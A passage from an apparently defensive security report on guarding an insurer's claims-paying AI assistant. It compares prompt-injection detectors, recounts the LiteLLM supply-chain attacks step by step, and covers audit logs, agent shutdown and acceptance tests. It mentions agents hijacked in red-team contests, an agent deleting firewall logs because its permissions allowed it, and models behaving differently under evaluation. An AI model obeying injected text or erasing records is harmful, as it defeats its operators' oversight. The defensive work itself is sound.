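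The false alarm rates below are for each detector's default setting. The detection rates are for a setting adjusted so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text in that test.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks blocked | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
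| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. The attacks in the main BIPIA test were not among them, but came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that looks like tool results, led both agent tests. A search of five of its training datasets found none of the test attacks. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on how closely the test resembles its training data, so the insurer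 should test candidate detectors on its own agents' traffic before choosing one.

False alarms can block a much larger share of tasks than of tool results, because a task usually involves several tool calls and one alert can stop it. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 tool results each, so ProtectAI v2 blocked 69% of tasks with a 30% false alarm rate. The flagged text was often trivial. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

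Even the best results do not resolve the base-rate problem. Zero false alarms in 339 results is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms in a million requests. Liu also chose the 1% settings on the same data used for scoring, which inflates the detectors' scores, and did not test commercial online services.

Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges, giving each the user's request and the tool's result. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent tests. That is respectable for models with no special training, but the best detectors caught more, and using these judges requires running a much larger model on every tool result.

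Text about security is especially likely to cause false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. One had an F1 score above 98% on familiar data but still flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. None of the three detectors they trained themselves could reach an F1 score of 95% while keeping the false alarm rate on those prompts below 10%, at any setting. They chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't predict the rates for ordinary traffic, but the insurer's alert-sorting agent reads this kind of text all day.

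*WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for agents that browse the web, found that running several detectors together caught more attacks. However, the combined false alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates because the detectors flagged different harmless text. The detectors also tended to miss attacks that contained no explicit instruction. All these tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector reduce its performance further.

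A detector is still useful for some jobs. The insurer could use one to flag suspicious invoices for human review, while the payments service enforces its limits on every payment, flagged or not.

### What a gateway concentrates

Hurier, in *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one*, describes an AI gateway as putting a company's tools and agents under one identity, policy and audit surface. Centralizing these controls also makes the gateway a good target. The insurer's gateways hold the model provider's keys, can obtain payment tokens, and may log prompts full of customers' personal details, and all 40 agents stop working if the gateways do.

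LiteLLM had examples of each kind of exposure in 2026. In March, its developers reported that some custom safety checks caused the gateway to log callers' API keys in plain text, readable by anyone with access to the logs. In April, they disclosed a flaw in the code that checks a caller's key. An attacker without a valid key could send a specially written one that the gateway's database would treat as a command. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) records that attackers have exploited the flaw, which gives access to the credentials the gateway manages. Research by the security company Sysdig, cited in ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), found that attempts began about 36 hours after the disclosure and targeted the tables that hold provider credentials.

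### The LiteLLM compromises of March and October 2026

On 24 March, attackers also published two malicious versions of LiteLLM itself, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build system. The build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up a compromised copy. That copy could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases because every step of the build shared one environment.

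The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes finding it by luck. A plugin in an engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, and a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

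The first-hand accounts differ on how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and says the first user report arrived after an hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and handled the removal. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, though automated systems often download the same package many times. In August, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

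LiteLLM responded by separating the stages of its build system and moving to short-lived publishing credentials. The October attack got past this by a different route. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the sequence:

- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
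- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, which the platform's agents used to propose code changes.
- With that token, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and switched off the protections on the release system.
- On 21 October at about 11:40 UTC, the attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. Releases normally needed approval from a device in LiteLLM's office, but staff had relaxed that rule earlier in the week.
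- PyPI froze the false version, 1.107.0, by 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM removed the last packaged copies from other registries by 14:20.

The agents on that platform needed only to propose code changes, but their token gave them control over all the company's repositories. A token limited to proposing changes would probably have stopped the attack at its second step.

This time the malware also took model providers' keys from the gateway's own database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

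In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it did not install the false releases. In October, however, the official packages labelled "latest" contained the malware. Checking the project's signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own release system had signed the false version.

Pinning the gateway to a known version would have protected the insurer both times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took whatever version was newest. It recommends recording the exact version and hash of each package and waiting a few days before installing new releases, and a three-day wait would have avoided both compromises.

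Waiting to update also carries risk, though. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a verified release. Version 1.82.6 contained the database flaw that attackers began to exploit in April, so an insurer that followed this advice and then forgot about it would have left its keys exposed. A three-day wait can't apply to urgent fixes, since the first attacks on this flaw came after a day and a half. PyPI suggests pairing the wait with a scanner that identifies security updates and lets them through early. Someone at the insurer should still look at each early update to the gateway, because the gateway protects so much.

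### Failing open or failing closed

A gateway or one of its checks will eventually stop responding. It can either fail open, which lets requests continue without the check, or fail closed, which blocks them until someone repairs it.

Good credential placement partly determines what happens when a gateway fails. If only the tool gateway can obtain payment tokens, the assistant can't pay anyone while the gateway is down. The insurer could keep a spare payment credential in the assistant for outages, but that would give everyone a permanent way to bypass the gateway. Running a second copy of the gateway on separate machines is safer, and handlers can make urgent payments through the ordinary payments screen. The second copy doesn't protect against a malicious release if the insurer updates both copies on the same day.

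The insurer has more choice when an individual check fails. If the service that verifies suppliers stops responding, the gateway should refuse payments, because paying a plumber a few hours late does much less harm than sending a large transfer to a thief. If the classifier that picks the cheapest model fails, the gateway can send everything to a default model from the approved list. If the injection detector fails, the insurer could let searches of its holiday policy continue but hold invoices from strangers until the detector is working again. Failing open for every request would give attackers a reason to overload the detector before sending a hostile invoice.

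## Recording, revoking and testing access

Even with narrow permissions and a gateway, the claims assistant will sometimes do something it shouldn't. The insurer then has to find out what happened and stop the assistant if necessary. Before anything goes wrong, the insurer also needs evidence that its controls work.

### The record of one payment

Suppose the plumber phones three weeks after the burst pipe claim to say the $1,800 never arrived. A record like this one would let an investigator establish who asked for the payment, where the money went and why the insurer's systems allowed it.

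| Field | Entry | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time and transaction number | 10:02 on 7 December 2026; one number shared by every service involved | Which log entries belong together |
| User | The handler's staff number | Who asked |
| Agent | The claims assistant's identifier and software version | Which program acted |
| Model version | The provider's September 2026 release | Which model chose the action |
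| Sources retrieved | Identifiers, versions and hashes of the policy terms, estimate and invoice | What the model had read |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 14 of the payment rules; limit $1,800 | Which rule let the payment through |
| Approval | Not required; or the number of the handler's approval, with the details she approved | Whether a person agreed to this exact payment |
| Tool arguments | $1,800, the supplier number, the bank account and the claim number | What the assistant requested |
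| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference | What the payments service did |

If the account in the tool arguments differs from the one in the supplier register, the payments service's check failed. If the two match, the investigator should find out who last changed the register.

The minimum record that Kasselman and colleagues propose would not be enough for her, because it leaves out the model version, the retrieved sources, the approval and the result. It covers the agent, the user, the tool, the requested action, the decision, any risk information behind the decision, the time, a number linking related records and any later revocation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote, does recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

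The insurer has to save what the model requested at the time, because running the same prompt again can produce a different response.

The gateways and the payments service should each log what they receive and do, because an intruder who controlled the assistant could falsify the assistant's own log. The insurer can then compare the logs every night. If the payments service made 412 payments for the assistant and the tool gateway forwarded only 411, someone has bypassed the gateway.

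### Making changes to the log detectable

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration can be detected. A common method is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If an intruder changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards. To catch this, the insurer can copy the latest hash every five minutes to a separate system with different administrators. Any change to an entry older than the last copy produces a mismatch. The intruder could still change entries written since the last copy. A chain of hashes also cannot reveal that an entry was false when a program wrote it.

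The joint guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete log records before it is carried out. In one example of the risk, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

### What to keep out of the log

Saving every prompt in full is the easiest way to record what the model read, but it copies claims files, medical details and sometimes fraud notes into a log that lacks the originals' access lists. An engineer looking into a slow search could then read documents she isn't allowed to open in SharePoint.

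Full prompts also take up a lot of storage. If each of the insurer's 40,000 daily searches puts ten passages of 2,000 characters into a prompt, the log will grow by about 800 megabytes of copied documents a day. Document identifiers and hashes take up much less space, but they are useful only if the document system keeps old versions. A sensible compromise is to save full prompts only for tasks that pay money or send data outside the company, encrypt them, delete them after perhaps 90 days, and log everyone who opens one. The insurer can keep the shorter record for as long as it keeps the claim.

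Logs should never contain access tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead. Hashing works for tokens because they are long and random. It does little to hide a nine-digit customer number, since a computer can hash all one billion possibilities and look for the match.

### Stopping a misused agent

Suppose an alert at 3 a.m. shows the assistant requesting payments on closed claims. The person on duty needs the authority to stop it without waiting for the head of claims, and a written order of steps:

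1. **Halt new work.** Stop handlers, timers and other agents from starting tasks, and have the tool gateway refuse the assistant's calls.
2. **Revoke credentials and grants.** Stop the identity service from renewing the assistant's credential, and cancel the grants that let it obtain access tokens for each handler. Cancel any permanent keys at older services.
3. **End sessions.** Close connections and logged-in sessions at every service, because some services check a credential only when a session begins.
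4. **Deal with sub-agents and queued jobs.** Find every helper the assistant started and every job it left waiting, then stop them.
5. **Reverse what can be reversed.** Use the audit record to list everything the assistant did since the trouble began, and ask the bank to recall the payments.

The order matters because an agent with a valid credential can start a new session seconds after someone ends the old one. But it should be flexible. For example, if a queued payment will go out in two minutes, someone should cancel it first.

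Sub-agents are easy to miss because a sub-agent may hold its own token, which stays valid after the assistant loses its credential. The joint guidance recommends that every delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, which would give the person on duty a list of sub-agents to stop. A queued job may still run without a token, because the payments service accepted it hours ago.

Some actions can't be undone. The insurer can correct a claims record from a backup, but it can't unsend a letter or take back a medical report that an outsider has read. It should also copy the assistant's machine before wiping it, and find whatever text misdirected the model. Otherwise the assistant may read the same invoice after it is restored and be misdirected again.

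Vendors sell parts of this procedure as a "kill switch". SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) describes one whose responses range from narrowing an agent's permissions to ending all of its authority. It also cites Orchid's finding that two-thirds of nonhuman accounts are inside individual applications, where standard identity tools can't reach them. Orchid has a commercial interest in that figure, but any such account would stay active after a shutdown that covered only the central identity service.

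### How long a disabled agent can keep working

The payments service may check access tokens locally, without confirming with the authorization server that they are still valid. If the assistant receives a 60-minute token just before the insurer disables the assistant, the service will accept that token for another hour. At 20 calls a minute, the assistant could make up to 1,200 more calls. If one call in 100 were an $1,800 payment, the insurer could lose $21,600.

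The insurer can shorten the token's life, have services check each token with the authorization server, or notify services when it revokes access.

| Method | Further calls at 20 a minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no live check | Up to 1,200 | Revocation has no effect until the token expires |
| Five-minute token, no live check | Up to 100 | Twelve times as many renewals |
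| Live check on every call | Almost none | Calls fail if the authorization server does |
| Live check, with answers reused for 30 seconds | Up to 10 | A short gap remains |
| Notification that takes ten seconds | About 3 | A lost notice leaves the token working until it expires |

Shorter-lived tokens are the simplest improvement because the services don't have to change. They add little load. If 500 handlers are using the assistant, five-minute tokens mean 6,000 renewals an hour, or fewer than two a second.

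In a live check, the service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is still active. Live checks suit payments, which are infrequent and costly to get wrong. The service must act on the reply each time. The joint guidance warns about services that check permission once at startup and keep relying on a stale "allow" decision.

Notifications work through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security events between systems. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes events for a revoked session, a changed credential, changed token contents and a changed risk level. The profile covers "human or robotic users" but has no event specifically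 for agents. When the insurer disables the assistant, its identity provider could send a signed "session revoked" message to the repair company, which would then end the assistant's session.

Kasselman and colleagues require anyone who receives such a message to enforce it "without undue delay" and to stop using stored decisions that it overrides, but they don't set a time limit. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's sample messages, the sender issues the notice 168 seconds after the revocation. The times are only illustrative, but a real delay of that length would allow 56 more calls.

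The insurer should ask exactly what a supplier supports before relying on its notifications. The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires a product to handle only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials or devices that break company policy, so a product could meet the profile and still ignore revoked sessions. The profile also lets receivers collect messages by polling, and a supplier that polls every five minutes cuts off access no faster than a five-minute token does. It does require senders to provide a test message on request, so the insurer can check that the connection still works.

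The insurer will probably want all three methods: five-minute tokens everywhere, a live check before each payment, and notifications to outside suppliers whose tokens last longer.

### Six acceptance tests

Someone who didn't build the controls should test them before the assistant goes live and after every large change.

| Test | How to run it | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | Put a unique invented phrase in files a test user may not read, then ask questions those files would answer | The phrase never enters the model's context |
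| Recently removed access | Remove a test user from a folder she could read, and keep searching | Her access ends within the promised time |
| Mixed audiences | Have a cleared user ask in a channel that includes someone who isn't cleared | The assistant leaves the restricted file out |
| Forbidden tool arguments | Send the payments service $1,801, another claim number and an unverified account, one at a time | The service refuses all three |
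| Blocked direct routes | Call the model provider and the payments service from the agent's machine without the gateways | Both connections fail |
| Timed shutdown | Disable a test agent that is making 20 harmless calls a minute, with a helper running and a job queued | Calls from all three stop within the time limit |

The tester should search both the model's context and its reply for the planted phrase, because a model may read a secret without repeating it. Each test also needs a user who is allowed to read the planted file. If that user can't find it either, the indexing program may have missed the file, and a clean result for the user without access doesn't show that the permissions work.

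Removing a user from a folder is a better test than removing her from a single file, because copied permissions can miss changes that files inherit from the folder. For the direct-route test, the tester should use her own working key for the model provider, so that only the firewall can block the call.

To check that the payments service rejects forbidden arguments, a tester should work in a test copy of the system and send the bad requests herself with the assistant's real token, as an intruder would. If she instead asks the assistant to overpay someone, the model may refuse, and she will learn nothing about the payments service. Sending the requests directly also avoids a problem described in the joint guidance, that models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

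The shutdown test should include a run with notifications switched off, to measure how long the assistant keeps working when a message gets lost. The tester can then try to reconstruct one of her own test payments from the logs.

### What zero leaks in 3,000 probes shows

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 searches for planted documents and none leaks. If each search independently had the same chance *p* of leaking, the chance of no leaks would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. She can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the leak rate. Dividing three by the number of searches gives this figure quickly.

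At 40,000 searches a day, a leak rate of 0.1% would still mean 40 leaks daily. She would need about 120,000 clean probes to lower the bound to one leak a day.

The bound also applies only to cases like those she tested. If her 3,000 probes covered fraud notes in SharePoint, they provide no evidence about the policy database. If they were 100 rewordings each of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent probes, which would give an upper bound of 9.5%. For a permission filter with fixed rules, testing more combinations of group, folder and file type is more useful than repeating one.

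A determined attacker searches for questions that get past a control instead of choosing them at random. If one wording in a million works, a random set of 3,000 probes has about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who keeps rephrasing may find it and then use it repeatedly.

Public competitions show how much persistence matters. NIST helped analyze one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a larger contest with 1.8 million attacks on agents that used 22 models. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. When the researchers built a benchmark from this data, its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A company that tested its agents with a random sample of the original attempts would therefore have greatly underestimated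 the risk from an attacker who used the best ones.

These contests tested whether people could manipulate models. A payment limit enforced outside the model should be much harder to bypass, but the insurer still needs skilled testers to look for gaps in it. Their report should include the effort as well as the result, for example that two people with full knowledge of the system spent ten days trying and could not get a payment through to an unverified account. That finding is still a judgment about effort and can't be converted into a leak rate.

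### What official guidance asks for

Neither the joint guidance nor NIST's current work requires the insurer to run any particular test. The joint guidance, from May 2026, recommends quite a few:

- trying agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, before they go live
- red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, including against groups of agents
- regular penetration tests, which look for ways to break in
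- regular checks on whether an agent can get round its guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approvals
- rehearsals of the plan for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent

It sets no pass marks, such as a maximum leak rate or shutdown time. It also acknowledges that evaluation methods are immature, may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on red teaming, adversarial testing and comprehensive logging.

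NIST is working on more specific guidance in the form of overlays. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. The agency plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released only an outline of the predictive AI overlay and postponed the first full drafts until between April and June. NIST's project page, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026, still offers only that outline and lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The agent overlay comes last in the planned series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027 if it has the resources.

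The January outline's candidate controls include event logging, review of audit records, penetration testing and fail-safe procedures. But its examples are systems that predict equipment failures or screen job applicants, so they don't cover an assistant that chooses its own tool calls.

In a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), NIST also asked the public how to secure agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common requests in the replies included an agent-specific overlay, standardized evaluation, and monitoring that can roll back an agent's actions.

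The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, advice the insurer may find harder to accept than any test. Reading medical details and paying invoices, as its assistant does, fall outside that limit. To follow the advice, the insurer would have to keep medical files away from the assistant and have a handler make the payments it prepares. These changes would remove much of the reason for building the assistant.

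## What enterprises have adopted and what they spend

Spending on products that protect AI is growing quickly from a small base. In August 2026, Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend $2.835 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and $4.783 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 1% of the $247.5 billion that Gartner expects them to spend on all information security, according to Software Strategies Blog's *$26B in identity deals closed in 2026* (2026), which draws on Gartner's paid research.

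| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) | Growth in 2027 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% | 18% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% | 15% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% | 10% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% | 9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% | 48% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% | 100% |

Broadly, application security protects AI software such as the claims assistant, and usage control governs what staff do with AI tools, including public chatbots. Governance platforms help a company track its AI systems and show that they comply with policy and law. Gartner's announcement doesn't define the "other" segment, which is larger than any two of the named segments combined.

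### Whether the total includes identity and permissions work

Suppose the insurer spends $215,000 on protecting its agents in 2026. It pays $60,000 for a gateway and $45,000 for extra licences from its identity supplier so that each agent can have its own credentials. Staff time to correct document permissions costs $80,000, and outside testers cost $30,000. Only the gateway clearly belongs in Gartner's total. A forecast of software sales would exclude the staff time and probably the testers.

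It is unclear whether the forecast includes the identity licences. None of the four named segments covers identity, and Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner places securing AI within "other security software" in its wider security forecast. This suggests Gartner counts most identity products elsewhere, though some agent-specific ones may be in the undefined segment. If so, the forecast leaves out much of the work that arguably does most to limit damage, such as narrowing permissions and keeping access lists correct.

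MarketsandMarkets puts spending on "AI trust, risk and security management" at $3.09 billion in 2026, close to Gartner's figure, but it also counts services and tools for monitoring AI. For 2030, Gartner expects $16.4 billion, more than twice Dell'Oro Group's forecast of nearly $8 billion.

### Where the 17-to-1 ratio comes from

In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that organisations would spend $51.347 billion on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, and it repeated the figure in May. This total includes both products that protect AI and security products that use it. Subtracting the $2.835 billion for securing AI leaves about $48.5 billion for security products that use AI, which Gartner calls "AI-amplified security". Gartner's two public tables give only the total, but Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup of agentic AI forecasts and market estimates, 2026* (2026) reports the same split. It calculates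 that companies invest 17 times as much in using AI for security as in protecting AI, and calls this a "structural imbalance".

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner describes most of the $48.5 billion as existing security spending that is moving to products with AI built in. Suppose the insurer pays $300,000 a year for software that protects its staff's laptops. If the supplier adds AI-driven threat detection, the next renewal can count towards the larger category even though the insurer pays the same price for much the same protection.

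The two categories also cover different things. A company with 2,000 laptops and 40 agents would presumably spend more on the laptops even if it protected both perfectly. Some spending in the larger category may also protect agents, because it includes identity tools with AI built in. The larger category also includes security services, whereas Gartner describes securing AI as software and platforms.

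Many companies may have had little to protect when Gartner first made this forecast. Software Strategies Blog cites a November 2025 McKinsey study in which 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but no more than 10% were scaling them in any one business function. Agents have since spread, and Gartner has raised its forecasts for AI infrastructure, but its AI security figures for 2026 and 2027 stayed the same in three successive editions. Demand for protection may be that steady, or Gartner may not have re-estimated it.

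Companies may well be spending too little on securing AI, but a ratio of spending on two product categories isn't enough to tell. The insurer would have to work out whether another $50,000 would prevent more losses if spent on its agents' permissions than on laptops.

### What official statistics and large surveys found

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage AI risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

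About a third of the group hadn't adopted any AI yet, so the 24% figure isn't the share of AI users that protect their AI. Businesses with such practices make up about 7% of all businesses, while 21% of all businesses had adopted AI. If every business with these practices already used AI, about 35% of AI users would have them.

The survey is also a poor guide to companies the size of the insurer. More than half of the businesses in the sample had fewer than ten staff, and only 155 were large. About 70 of the large businesses (45%) had adopted AI, so any estimate for that group would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, judged the survey clear and insightful in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, but told DSIT to state margins of error plainly.

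AI use has grown since the survey. In June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used at least one AI technology, as did 49% of those with 250 or more.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure for protection. In its survey, 64% of respondents said their organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and used 804 qualified responses. Respondents included senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, so they were not a representative sample of companies. The report also found that 40% of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically, which leaves 24% that had a process but checked only once.

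The UK's 24% and the Forum's 64% can both be right. A small shop considering a chatbot counts towards the first figure but is unlikely to have anyone in the second survey. A company could also assess a tool before buying it and then do nothing to manage it. Neither survey shows whether the assessment was any good, or whether it covered the tool's permissions.

### Adoption by control

IBM's annual breach study collects data on specific controls, but only from organisations that have recently had a data breach. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the interviews, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the study. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that the study's sample is not statistical, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for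 it. The researchers say the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. This is the closest figure here for adoption of retrieval permissions, but it doesn't show whether a company limits which documents each user can retrieve or just requires a password to open the assistant.

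Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations secured nonhuman identities, such as service accounts and API keys, within their AI workflows. Of those, 55% managed the identities from creation to removal, 39% used tools to store and control secrets, and 36% monitored behaviour. So only about a quarter of all the organisations managed these identities from creation to removal, as the insurer must if it wants retired agents to lose their access. The survey question doesn't establish whether each agent had its own identity.

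Evidence on inventories is weaker. ComplexDiscovery reports that 29% of organisations regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, down from 34% a year earlier. But in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the 34% applied only to the 37% of organisations that had AI governance policies, or about 13% of the whole sample. If IBM counted the same way in 2026, when 32% had policies, only about 9% of all organisations surveyed ran regular audits. A periodic audit also falls short of the up-to-date list of agents, owners and permissions that the insurer needs.

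In IBM's annual studies, the share of organisations reporting security incidents that involved unsanctioned AI rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. IBM studies different organisations each year, so this doesn't show that the problem doubled at any particular company. Some organisations may also be reporting these incidents because they have started looking for them.

| Control | Closest available figure | Main weakness |
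|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 29% audit for unsanctioned AI (IBM, 2026) | The share may apply only to organisations with AI policies |
| Security check before deployment | 64% have a process (World Economic Forum, 2025) | Not a representative sample; quality unknown |
| Agent identities | 46% secure nonhuman identities in AI workflows (IBM, 2026) | Doesn't show whether each agent has its own |
| Access policies | 40% control access to AI models and data (IBM, 2026) | Includes both strict and loose controls |
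| Gateways | $251 million in sales (Gartner, 2026) | Money, not users; leaves out free software |
| Retrieval permissions | At most a part of the 40% above | No separate figure |

Sales are a particularly poor measure of gateway use because many companies run free gateways. An insurer that ran the open-source LiteLLM, for example, would add nothing to Gartner's figure. A company that turns on the permission filter in a search service it already pays for may not add to it either.

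Numbers from vendor polls are more dramatic. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries and found that weak management of nonhuman identities was the root cause of more than 40% of successful breaches (Apostol, 2026, *Sophos 2026 Report Details Escalating Security Threats*). These identities include service accounts that have nothing to do with AI, and Sophos has a commercial interest in the result. The finding supports giving machines better credentials in general, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause breaches.

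### Why the 97% figure proves little

The best-known statistic about AI access controls comes from the 2025 edition of the breach study. IBM (2025) announced that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application reported "not having AI access controls in place". The announcement's headline and the full report use the weaker wording that these organisations lacked "proper" controls, which also covers companies that had controls but configured them badly.

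The 97% also represents only about 76 of 78 organisations, because just 13% of the 600 had such a breach. More importantly, IBM didn't report how many of the other organisations lacked the same controls. Access controls might matter a great deal if that figure was 50%, but they made no visible difference if it was also 97%.

By a rough calculation from the 2026 edition's figures, about 8% of organisations with an AI-related breach had access controls, compared with 49% of those without one. Of the 602 organisations, about 21% (126) had an AI-related breach, and 92% of these lacked proper access controls, which leaves about ten that had them. Across the whole sample, 40% (about 241) had access controls on AI models and data, so about 231 of the 476 organisations without an AI-related breach had them.

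The difference is large and in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The two figures may come from differently worded questions, and a company whose AI has just been breached is likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". Organisations with good access controls probably also do many other things well, which could explain some of the difference. Every organisation in the comparison had some kind of data breach, so it can't show how controls affect companies in general.

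### Averages and plans that lose their context

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a figure that sellers of AI security may quote. In DSIT's survey, UK businesses gave much lower estimates of the cost of their most disruptive breach or attack of the year. The median was £0 overall and £30 for medium and large businesses, whose 95th percentile was £10,000.

The gap comes mostly from what each study counts. DSIT includes attacks that failed, such as a fraudulent email that staff ignored, while IBM studies organisations that lost data. A few enormous losses also raise an average but hardly affect a median. The insurer shouldn't multiply IBM's average by DSIT's 69% of large businesses that had a breach or attack, because that would apply the cost of a serious data loss to thousands of failed emails.

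IBM's figures on spending plans need similar care. IBM reports that 85% of organisations planned to increase security spending after learning about advanced AI's hacking abilities, compared with 64% that planned to do so after a breach. The 85% comes from a follow-up survey in May 2026, which 456 of the original organisations answered. It covers only the 356 that already knew about these models, so about 303 organisations planned an increase. If none of the other 100 did, the share of all respondents was 66%, close to the 64% after a breach. These were also plans rather than purchases, and the question was about security in general.

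### A statistic that NIST did not publish

CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, claims in *NIST Proposes OAuth 2.0 for AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that more than 60% of enterprise agent deployments in 2025 relied on static API keys or shared credentials. It attributes the figure to NIST's concept paper on agent identity.

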